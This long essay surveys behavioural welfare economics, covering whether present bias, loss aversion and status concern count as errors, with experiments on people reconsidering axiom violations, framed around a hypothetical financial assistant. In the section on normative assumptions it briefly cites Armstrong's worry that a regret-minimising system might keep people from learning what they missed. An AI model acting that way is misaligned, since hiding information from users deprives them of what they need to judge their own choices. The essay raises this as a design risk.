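Bernheim and Rangel originally allowed analysts to discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention, their handling of information or their ability to do what they wanted. In Bernheim's 2016 version, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with information they had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding.

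His example is Norma, who picks a yellow box because she remembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. If she opens it and says she would have been happier with apples, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified a mistake. American visitors to London who look left and step in front of a bus make the same kind of mistake, since they know which side the traffic comes from but act as if they didn't.

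This definition avoids the circular reasoning behind many others, in which analysts identify mistakes by comparing choices with "true preferences" and identify true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim doubts that true preferences exist at all. He suggests that people weigh the different parts of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the occasion. If so, better data wouldn't reveal an answer within the gap in P\* between 101 and 126.

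Bernheim disagrees with economists who treat the patient plan as the real preference of a person with present bias. The same mathematics fits someone who is happiest living in the moment and overthinks decisions about the future. He wonders whether economists who favour the patient plan are just successful workaholics who want other people to live the same way. He makes an exception for drug addiction, citing evidence that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the connection. That argument doesn't extend to every purchase on payday. Concern for status also passes his test, because a person who buys a car to outdo the neighbours may understand exactly what they are buying.

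Some undersaving would fail it. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $7,040 in 40 years, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect $3,000. Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi tested a lesson on compound interest. They asked people how much they would pay for an investment described in two ways, for instance as $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days, or as $24 in 15 days. These are worth the same, to within a few cents. If a person values them differently and also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers treat the person's valuation of the plain $24 as correct.

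The lesson improved people's understanding of compound interest and raised their valuations of investments that pay it, which people tend to undervalue. But it didn't improve their decisions overall. Their behaviour changed because of the motivational part of the lesson, which affected people whether or not they had been undervaluing the investments. An assistant that explains compound interest with enough enthusiasm might likewise get users to save more without helping them save the right amount.

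Sugden objects to the method itself. Investment firms quote both growth rates and final sums, and he regards these as equally correct ways to describe an investment. Someone without financial training may never work out the final sum before naming a price, so failing a test on compound interest doesn't show that a false belief about the sum led to the price. This is a fair point about how people think, but a person who expects $19 and receives $24 has made a mistake they can recognise without any theory of rational choice, and an assistant could ask what they expect before it steps in.

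### Valuing opportunity instead of preference

Sugden's own proposal, in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), is to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by people's preferences, which he doesn't assume are coherent. He compares this to choosing a pension plan at 30, when you don't know whether at 80 you will want a world cruise, nursing care or a large bequest to a home for stray dogs. You can still tell that a larger pension would be better than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can say so without judging what matters in your life.

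An assistant built on this idea would look for more and better options and let the user choose among them. It would never have to decide whether impatience was an error. Sugden thinks nothing would be lost by leaving that undecided, since psychologists can explain why choices vary with context without calling any choice correct.

The pension example works because other things are equal. But the dispute about saving is over how much a person should give up at 30 to have more at 80, so more opportunity at one age means less at the other. Likewise, if the assistant offers to lock in the 110, the offer adds an option today, but accepting it removes one on day 30. Sugden admits that he says relatively little in his book about people who know they have self-control problems, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. Two-thirds of the food company's employees said they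 were saving too little, which suggests that such people may be quite common, though it is unclear what the employees meant.

In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo welcome Sugden's approach but consider it insufficient. They argue that, in addition to options, people need certain capabilities to feel in control of their actions. Sugden replies that a sense of control, like health, matters to people and is something they can pursue through the options they have, for example by taking a more interesting job at lower pay. This is a good answer for someone choosing between jobs, but it is less helpful to someone who keeps choosing what they had resolved to avoid.

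### Making choices consistent

Many behavioural economists think that people have coherent preferences, but that flaws in their decision-making hide them. Economists usually require preferences to obey *choice axioms*. One is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Another requirement is that irrelevant features of the context make no difference. When people's choices break these rules, the analyst tries to work out what they would have chosen if they had reasoned properly, and treats that as what they want. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

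Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous in their book *Nudge*, argue that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their remedy is *libertarian paternalism*, which steers people towards better choices without taking any options away. In their standard example, a cafeteria director knows customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she may as well put the fruit there. Thaler and Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off by their own judgement.

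In the terms of the earlier sections, purification attributes whatever makes choices inconsistent to the planner and the rest to the reward function. In one version, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about medical risks. They propose fitting prospect theory's equation to the answers, removing the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and basing the decision on what remains.

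Suppose a patient's survey answers show that they give losses twice the weight of gains. An operation has an even chance of adding 4 healthy years and an even chance of taking away 2.5. With the patient's own weights, the operation is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 2.5 = −0.5 years, so the patient would refuse. If the physician resets the weight on losses to 1, it is worth 0.75 years and goes ahead. This is an improvement if the extra weight came from how the survey questions were framed, but it overrules the patient if they really dread losing years they already expect to have.

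Present bias fails the consistency test because it makes people reverse their plans. Loss aversion also fails when a change of wording turns the same outcome from a gain into a loss. Someone who gives each year half the weight of the year before passes, no matter how poor this leaves them in old age, because they never reverse a plan. Concern for status also passes, since a person can rank every combination of their own income and their neighbour's without contradicting themselves.

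Even when choices fail the test, the failure doesn't show how to correct them. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante and colleagues point out that calling this difference irrational doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, the impatient person choosing between the 100 and the 110 could become consistent by always waiting, or by planning from the start to take the 100.

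### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object more fundamentally that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to recover what that agent would choose. Nobody has described how this inner agent reasons or found evidence that people have one. There is little reason to expect even System 2, some psychologists' term for slow, reflective thought, to act as this agent and produce a complete set of preferences by itself, because it probably evolved as an addition to faster, automatic processes.

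They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. In that case, Joe's inconsistency isn't a sign of faulty reasoning either, and there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria director to satisfy.

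Hausman replied that we can sometimes see what matters most to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would be better off with the fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which regret reflects his real self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is.

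*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a better reply. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We can then apply consistency to Joe as an outside standard, without assuming there is a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the psychological complaint but doesn't settle which of two conflicting attitudes Joe should give up.

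The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) thinks the critique is powerful against much of the field but that one version of purification survives it. According to Sugden, she proposes starting from a person's current interests and asking what they would prefer after ideal, well-informed reasoning that left those interests unchanged. Sugden responds that a person's sense of what matters may shift with momentary cues, just as their choice of snack does. How far it shifts is an empirical question, and probably differs between cake and, say, the welfare of one's children.

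The critics accept some corrections. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Infante and colleagues call this a mistake because the tariffs have an objective ranking by price. An assistant could switch a user's tariff on the same grounds, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for this year and next.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to a choice between two principles: that what is good for a person doesn't change with irrelevant context, and that the person's own choices determine what is good for them. An analyst can hold both as long as people choose consistently. When they don't, an analyst who purifies preferences keeps the principle about context and overrules some of the choices, while one who uses P\* respects the choices and accepts that some questions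 have no answer.

### Judging by well-being

A third approach judges choices by how well people's lives go. Kahneman and others revived Jeremy Bentham's idea of *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain people feel when an outcome arrives, and distinguished it from the weight people give that outcome when they choose. Researchers can try to measure experienced utility by prompting people on their phones throughout the day to report how they feel.

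These measurements could help distinguish Reading A from Reading B. If money on the spot brought 25 percent more enjoyment than money arranged in advance, the difference should show in how people feel when they spend it. The measurements could also reveal errors of prediction. For example, people may move to California expecting to be happier and end up no happier than before. Loss aversion would be an error to the extent that people overestimate how much a loss will hurt, and concern for status would count as a genuine value to the extent that falling behind makes people miserable.

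However, they can't show how much later feelings should count. In the first section's example, spending brings 10 units of good now and saving brings 15 later. If every moment counts equally, saving is better by 5. If later moments get a weight of 0.6, saving is worth 9 and spending is better. Bernheim points out that even a perfect record of someone's feelings contains no such weight. A designer who adds up the moments with equal weight therefore assumes that all discounting is an error, including the steady kind that passes the consistency test.

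Feelings are hard to measure. According to Bernheim, patients with colostomies (surgical openings for waste) report being about as happy as everyone else, but are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. They may now use the middle of the scale for their new normal life. In his pilot surveys with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, although such ratings were common for earlier periods of their lives. When people answer broader questions about satisfaction with life, they give extra weight to whatever is on their mind at the time.

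Bernheim suggests using these reports, together with other measurements, to predict what well-informed people would choose. Researchers then don't have to decide whether "happiness" or "life satisfaction" is the right question, since both can contribute to the prediction. But this approach treats well-being as evidence about choice, so it gives up the standard independent of choice that attracted people to well-being.

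People also care about things other than how they feel. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines a professional tennis player who no longer finds the game much fun but wants to see how good she can get. An assistant that maximised her mood might advise her to retire. *Objective accounts* of well-being avoid this problem by holding that some things, perhaps including health, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On such an account, an impatient life that ended in poverty could be a bad one even if the person had no regrets, and outranking the neighbours could be worth nothing. Sunstein worries that objective accounts leave too little room for the variety of good lives. He thinks they are most convincing when people's preferences lead to lives that are painful, brutal or short.

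### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who judges people's choices by well-being may end up overruling people for their own good. John Stuart Mill's main argument against this was that people know far more about their own lives than any official does. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that steering people away from their own decisions, even bad ones, can offend their dignity.

Sunstein replies by distinguishing paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A GPS device corrects a driver's route without changing the destination. Calorie labels on a menu similarly help someone who wants to lose weight but doesn't know how many calories are in lunch. He proposes a working presumption that people are the best judges of what will promote their own well-being, provided they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Evidence that a choice will make someone's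 life much worse can override the presumption.

This is a convincing defence of calorie labels, but applied to impatience it faces a difficulty that Sunstein himself raises against Bernheim, who wants analysts to defer to people about their ultimate aims. Norma chooses the red box to get apples, but she wants the apples for a good snack, and the snack for a good afternoon. If the only real end is a good life, almost every choice is about means, and an outsider can overrule nearly anything while claiming to respect a person's ends. Someone who takes the 100 today may be choosing a poor means to a comfortable life, or may want to live in the present for its own sake. Sunstein's presumption can't settle which, because under it a person's judgement counts only if it is free of certain biases, and present bias is one of them.

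Paternalism is less worrying in an assistant than in a law if users can switch the assistant off and know when it is steering them. A mistaken verdict on a tendency is then easier to undo, but the designer still has to choose one. The three approaches give the following answers on three of the disputed tendencies.

| Tendency | Respect choices | Make choices consistent | Judge by well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
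| Present bias | No verdict where choices reverse, unless the person misunderstood the options | An error, though the axioms don't show which choice to keep | An error if waiting brings more good overall, which depends on the weight of later moments |
| Loss aversion | A range of acceptable values, such as $3.12 to $7.12 for a mug | An error where only the wording makes an outcome a loss | A value as far as losses really hurt more, and an error beyond that |
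| Status concern | A value | A value | A value as far as rank affects how people feel, though an objective account may give it no weight |

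## Do people call their own tendencies mistakes when they reflect?

A person may take 100 today over 110 tomorrow but plan to wait the extra day when both payments are a month away. A consistency test can't show which choice to give up, so the obvious next step is to ask the person.

On the *endorsement* criterion, a tendency is an error if the person would disown it once they knew the relevant facts and had thought it over, and a value if they would stand by it. The assistant has a reason to treat present bias as part of the planner if someone looks at both choices and wishes they had waited, and a reason to leave their choices alone if they say that money now is simply worth more to them. The criterion depends on what people *would* say under good conditions, so anyone who uses it has to decide which conditions are good and then get people close to them.

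### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, which he called *second-order desires*. Two addicts can crave a drug equally while one hates the craving and the other is happy with it. Frankfurt thought that when the craving wins, it moves the unhappy addict against his own will. An assistant could sort impulse purchases the same way, by whether the buyer is happy to have the urge. This would be harder when the second-order desire is itself doubtful, as when someone wishes they enjoyed saving mainly because their parents did.

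In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to the whole species. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. The AI would act only as far as people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would have to predict what people would want after all that reflection, and nobody could check the prediction against a real person's answer.

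The economist Itzhak Gilboa has a version that researchers can test. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Gilboa calls a person's behavior rational if they don't wish to change it after someone has taken them through an analysis of it. On this definition, taking the 100 could be rational for one person and irrational for another.

People can also disown a reaction they still have. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives the example of someone who enjoys a first taste of escamoles, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, this person decides that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to putting insects in the mouth, and partly overrides it. The essay treats people's opinions about their values as beliefs, which they revise as evidence comes in. If that is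 right, what people endorse is good evidence of what they value, but they can still be wrong about it.

### Regret and answers as normative assumptions

Armstrong, by contrast, argues that a value learner's normative assumption is part of the definition of what the person wants. In *Normative assumptions*, he tries assuming that people's expressions of regret are accurate.

In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Without further assumptions, this doesn't show which gift they prefer, since they might just like making certain sounds after certain gifts. If we assume that stated regret is accurate, we can conclude that they prefer the sword.

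Even then, the observer can't rule out a planner that always does the opposite of what would serve the person. Such a person wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie. So Armstrong lets the person do things that raise or lower their chances of getting the sword. If they keep trying to get what they later say they are glad to have, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity can help distinguish a planner from its reverse once an assumption has fixed what the person's words mean, though it couldn't do so alone.

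The assumption is only sometimes true. Someone who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved relative will probably say they are happy with it, whatever it is. A designer who tries to list all such exceptions soon needs a complicated theory of regret, and simplicity no longer helps much. Armstrong also warns that a system relying on regret alone might end up only minimising regret. It could, for instance, keep people from finding out what they had missed.

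A second *Normative assumptions* essay considers trusting people's answers more generally. People lie, and they are often wrong about themselves, so a designer might train the system on examples of honest and misleading answers. But people would have to label those examples, so the system would still depend on their answers. Armstrong suggests first teaching the system to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, before letting it interpret what they say. He concedes that the system would still be learning from human answers, but he expects it to go wrong less badly.

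He also explains why people agree so readily about some biases. Suppose buyers in a quiet classroom offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. Nearly everyone calls that a bias. Now suppose they offer more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them. This is harder to classify, because refusing to pay much to someone who has insulted you looks perfectly rational if the whole exchange is going to be broadcast. The offers could be the same in each case, but people think it can matter whether the seller insulted you, and nobody thinks a random number matters. With the 100 and the 110, people disagree about whether it matters that the money comes today, so this method gives no answer where a designer most needs one.

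Experiments can show whether people reach a stable verdict on their own choices when asked, but they can't confirm that endorsement is the right standard. Nearly all the good experiments have used lotteries.

### Savage's second thoughts

The experiments go back to a lunch in Paris in May 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, a statistician, to choose between some hypothetical gambles. Savage was in Paris to present his axioms of rational choice, and his answers broke one of them. He later looked at the gambles another way, reversed one of his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error, though he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

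The axiom says that an outcome two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Paris should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and a toaster to a coin flip between Paris and a toaster, because the toaster is equally likely either way. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*. Economists call a closely related rule for gambles with known probabilities *independence*.

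Savage had more reason than most people to side with his own theory. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people without that stake a similar chance to reconsider. After answering questions like Allais's, people who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's argument against it. When they all chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

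That study used a small sample and imaginary choices, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that Humphrey and Kruse have since replicated the result. Humphrey and Kruse used 147 students and real money. Before the arguments, 60 students broke the axiom, and afterwards 61 did. The arguments changed many students' minds, but in both directions. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 started following it, while 33 of the other 87 stopped.

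At first, the students who broke the axiom split fairly evenly between the way Allais had defended and the reverse. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 broke it in Allais's way. Nobody had read a defence of the reverse pattern, so some of this shift was to be expected. Still, it suggests that people reject a choice when they can find no reason for it, and may keep one that breaks an axiom when they can find a reason. Humphrey and Meickmann reported similar results for the rule that delaying both payments equally shouldn't change the choice. This is the rule that the person with the 100 and the 110 breaks.

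This complicates the endorsement criterion, since the considered view of about 65 of the 147 students depended on having just read a paragraph. It doesn't show that they would have agreed with any argument. Savage's argument persuaded 53 percent of the people who read it, while Allais's persuaded only 36 percent to adopt the pattern he defended. In a related experiment, Kruse found that people switched about as often when they saw both arguments as when they saw only the opposing one.

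### Asking people for their rules first

Because an argument from an experimenter carries some authority, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried confronting people with their own opinions instead. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them 18 rules for choosing between lotteries. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants didn't know which lotteries a rule would apply to. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before deciding, and any decision could determine their earnings.

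Six of the rules were standard axioms. Six more, the *control rules*, were the same axioms with their conclusions reversed, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". The other six were meaningless fillers. People asked for the axioms about 85 percent of the time and for the control rules about 10 percent of the time.

They then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants tended to break the axioms on them. People who had asked for an axiom did not follow it more often than those who had not. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

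In the last stage, people saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and the lotteries they had picked. In one example, someone picks a 20 percent chance of $10 when the other options are a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. But when the $7 lottery isn't available, the same person picks the 40 percent chance of $6. The screen showed the rule next to both choices, with a note that following the rule would have led to a different choice. The person could drop the rule, change either choice, do both or do nothing.

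In 47 percent of these 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. In 13 percent they dropped the rule, and in 37 percent they left the conflict as it was. The results varied widely between axioms. In the table, the first column of percentages gives shares of people, and the others give shares of conflicts.

| Axiom | What it requires | Chose the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
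|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Don't switch because an option you rejected disappears | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch because a part that both lotteries share has changed | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
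| Independence | Don't switch because both lotteries now include the same third one | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery that is at least as likely to reach every prize level | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

This method has an advantage over having an economist make people's choices consistent, because the person decides which of the clashing choices to change, as Savage did. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's change of mind therefore doesn't support the idea that economists can identify other people's errors.

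### Which violations do people disown?

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards. Bayle and colleagues checked whether this held for each axiom separately. They reanalysed the data so that a person who violated one axiom many times was not counted many times, and they compared each axiom with its opposite. The comparison matters because some people will change their choices to fit any rule they have agreed to, even a silly one.

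People were clearly more willing to change their lottery choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for independence, dominance, branch independence and consistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own follow-up, with 500 people online, also found no difference for independence. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts with it, and changed them to fit its opposite equally often.

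Some of these results rest on few conflicts. People fixed conflicts with consistency more often than conflicts with any other axiom, but so few had asked for its opposite that there were only seven conflicts to compare them with. This comparison is therefore almost no evidence about whether people accept consistency. The finding for transitivity rests on 41 conflicts with the axiom and 22 with its opposite.

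Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. The main result held up but was much weaker. People who had chosen the axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations by changing their lottery choices, against 7 percent for the opposite rule. The figure for the axiom was 71 percent in the original laboratory data. The opposite rule was also more popular online, where 51 percent of participants asked for it, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. It's unlikely that half of them wanted to switch between two options whenever a third disappeared, so many probably misunderstood the rule or weren't paying attention.

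When people don't correct a violation, they may reject the axiom, or they may not see that they have broken it. Bayle and colleagues lean towards thinking that people reject independence, because this fits with decades of people defending Allais's pattern. But they point out that independence, branch independence and dominance involve lotteries combined with other lotteries, which people find hard to think about. People seem not to have noticed when they violated dominance, since it was the most popular axiom but the one whose violations they were least likely to fix.

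Tiredness may explain some of the remaining conflicts that people left unrevised. In a version of the laboratory experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

Changing a choice to fit an axiom isn't always a sign of reflection either. In the online experiment on independence, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 percent versus 17 percent). People with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation, but if careful thought led people to side with the axiom, one would expect the opposite pattern.

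### When breaking a rule has a reason behind it

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too good. Almost any sensible rule seems attractive next to an obviously absurd one, and nothing in the experiment suggested why someone might want to break an axiom.

One of their own questions gives people a reason to violate dominance. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100. The first lottery pays €30 on 20 of the numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The second pays €30 on 20 numbers, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42. The first gives four more chances in a hundred of winning €9, so it is worth 36 cents more on average. But the €30 prizes fall on different numbers. When the second lottery pays €30, the first pays nothing, whereas when the first pays €30, the second still pays €9. Someone who would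 be miserable at getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30 might reasonably give up 36 cents to avoid that risk.

Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment with 237 students in Bonn. They left out the control rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and showed what each lottery would pay on every number. At the end, students reviewed all their choices about an axiom together, including those that had followed it. Some of the axioms were much less popular than in Ohio. Dominance still appealed to 83 percent of students, but only 68 percent wanted transitivity and 40 percent wanted branch independence, about half the Ohio figure for branch independence.

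The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the student ended up wanting to follow the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the student ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases in these two categories, about 70 percent were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity. Dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of each.

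This count is biased towards classifying violations as intentional. It treats students as breaking a rule on purpose if they rejected it at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the review without changing anything. Students counted as having made a mistake only if they went back and changed something, in a session that lasted 90 minutes on average. Nielsen and Rehbeck's count is biased the other way. They asked people to reconsider only if they had chosen a rule and then broken it, so their 468 conflicts exclude anyone who rejected the rule from the start. The true share of mistakes probably lies between the two results, but it is hard to say where.

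### Reconsidering retirement investments

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used choices closer to those a financial assistant would face. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments that would determine their yearly spending from age 65. The same investments appeared in different forms, such as a single lottery and a lottery that led to further lotteries. The researchers split independence into six simpler rules so that students could see what each one required.

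When a student chose differently in two versions of the same question, the researchers showed both choices on one screen. The student picked one of two statements, that it made sense to choose the same way in both versions or that it made sense to choose differently, and could then revise either choice, both or neither. When a student's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the student could rank the options or decline to.

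Among the 237 invited students who came to a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4 percent of the possible cases at the start to 8.4 percent at the end of the second session. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent. The exception among the six rules, which students broke as often as before, says that an outcome that could have happened but didn't should make no difference to a choice.

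These results favor the axioms much more than the Bonn results do. This may be partly because Benjamin and colleagues explained the rules in smaller pieces, and partly because the students had no money at stake and were prompted several times to reconsider inconsistent choices.

### Did the experimenters suggest the answer?

If a researcher points to two of your choices and asks whether you would like to change them, you may well conclude that you should. Researchers who run these experiments worry about this.

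Nielsen and Rehbeck rely on the control rules. If people were choosing rules out of a general wish to please the experimenter or avoid making decisions, they should have chosen the absurd rules as well, and in the laboratory they mostly didn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck also kept the wording neutral and let people resolve a conflict in either direction. This is good evidence against the idea that people agree with whatever is on the screen, but weaker evidence against the idea that they agree with whatever looks like the right answer, because nobody would think the absurd rules were the right answer.

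About half the time, as a placebo, Benjamin and colleagues offered students the chance to revise choices that were already consistent. Students who attended both sessions changed 1.9 percent of those choices, compared with 46.0 percent of the inconsistent ones, so the offer alone had almost no effect. Students could still have felt caught out when they saw that two of their answers didn't match, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that explaining a violation to people always puts some pressure on them.

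Removing all the pressure may be impossible. Showing people only the axiom makes it look authoritative, but laying out the lotteries so that people notice what they might miss out on gives them a reason to break it. Herweg and colleagues tested the effect of a grid designed to bring out possible regrets by showing about half their students the lotteries in plain text instead. This made no systematic difference to what the students did, so the results don't seem to depend on the grid. However, both versions spelled out what each lottery would pay on every number.

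### Can reflection correct a tendency that everyone shares?

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the students' risk aversion before and after they reconsidered. The random variation in their choices fell by 70 percent. Their average risk aversion showed no systematic change, although the estimates were noisy.

One would expect this if the students really wanted to avoid risk and had been expressing it carelessly, but also if they shared an excessive fear of risk that reflection did not remove. Having one person think again may work like averaging over many people, which cancels individual errors but leaves shared ones. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar weakness. If thinking faster and knowing more left a shared mistake intact, everyone's improved wishes would include it, and the AI would treat their agreement as permission to act.

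People do sometimes reject a tendency that everyone has when they reflect on it, as when they measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure and accept that they are equal. Savage stood by his axiom even though he still felt drawn to the gambles that violated it. In both cases the person had something to check the tendency against, a ruler for the lines and an argument for the gambles. It is less clear what someone deciding how much next year matters could check their judgment against.

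A defender of the endorsement criterion can reply that this objection makes no sense. If a person knows all the facts, has thought about them for as long as they like and still prefers to avoid risk, then avoiding risk is one of their aims and can't be an error by their own standards. That seems right if the person had a real chance of noticing a mistake, but is less convincing otherwise. The three-year-olds who point at the tray with five treats might insist that they had pointed at the right one, but nobody would conclude that they wanted the two treats they got instead.

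The experiments also had people reconsider only whether their choices should fit an axiom. Some researchers asked everyone to think again, and others asked only the people who had broken a rule. Discounting the future at a steady rate and caring about status break no such axiom, so these experiments would never lead people to ask whether they discount too steeply or care too much about status. A designer who wants to know whether users endorse those tendencies needs some other way to raise the question.

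## Is caring less about the future an error?

People can make the same choice for different reasons, and whether someone discounts the future too steeply depends on why they discount it. A person who takes $100 now over a larger sum later may doubt that the later sum will arrive, or may expect to be richer by then and need it less. They may instead care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, which philosophers and economists call *pure time preference*. Or they may have present bias, and give extra weight only to what happens immediately.

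Economists and psychologists describe discounting by the weight a person gives to a benefit *t* years away, where an immediate benefit has a weight of 1. They mostly use one of these formulas:

| Type of discounting | Weight after *t* years | Example | Value lost by waiting from now to year 1 | Value lost by waiting from year 10 to year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *δ*^*t* | *δ* = 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
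| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + *kt*) | *k* = 0.1 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | *β* × *δ*^*t* for any *t* above 0 | *β* = 0.8, *δ* = 0.97 | 22.4% | 3% |

People who discount exponentially never change a plan just because time has passed, since a year's delay reduces a reward's value to them by the same proportion whether the year starts today or in a decade. The quasi-hyperbolic formula adds present bias to exponential discounting, as in the earlier example of the person choosing between 100 and 110.

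### When the future is risky or richer

Suppose a promised payment has a 5 percent chance of falling through each year, perhaps because the company that owes it might fail. The chance that it hasn't fallen through after *t* years is 0.95^*t*. Someone who cares equally about every year of their life would therefore value $100 in ten years at 0.95^10 × $100, or about $60. Someone who is certain to get the money, but discounts exponentially with *δ* = 0.95, would also value it at about $60. An observer who didn't know about the risk would conclude that the two people were equally impatient.

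They would behave differently if an assistant found them an insured account. If the choice were between $100 now and a guaranteed $120 in ten years, with no inflation, the first person would wait, while the second would take the $100 because the later $120 is worth only about $72 to that person now.

A risk of unknown size can even produce the hyperbolic pattern. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent. The payment has an 89 percent chance of lasting the first year, so waiting that year lowers its expected value by 11 percent. Waiting from year 10 to year 11 lowers it by only about 4 percent, because a payment that has already lasted ten years probably carries the smaller risk. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt 2026) shows more generally that if the possible risks follow an exponential distribution, the average weight is exactly 1 / (1 + *kt*), where *k*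 is the average risk.

This person is consistent. If the payment is still there in ten years, they will think, as they do today, that waiting an eleventh year costs about 4 percent. So hyperbolic answers to questions asked on a single day don't show that someone will abandon their plans.

People who expect to be richer also have a reason to discount money without caring any less about the future. The rate at which they should discount extra money is

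*ρ* + *η* × *g*

where *ρ* is their pure time preference, *g* is how fast their spending is growing, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. With *η* = 2 and spending that grows by 2 percent a year, someone with no pure time preference at all should discount extra money by 4 percent a year.

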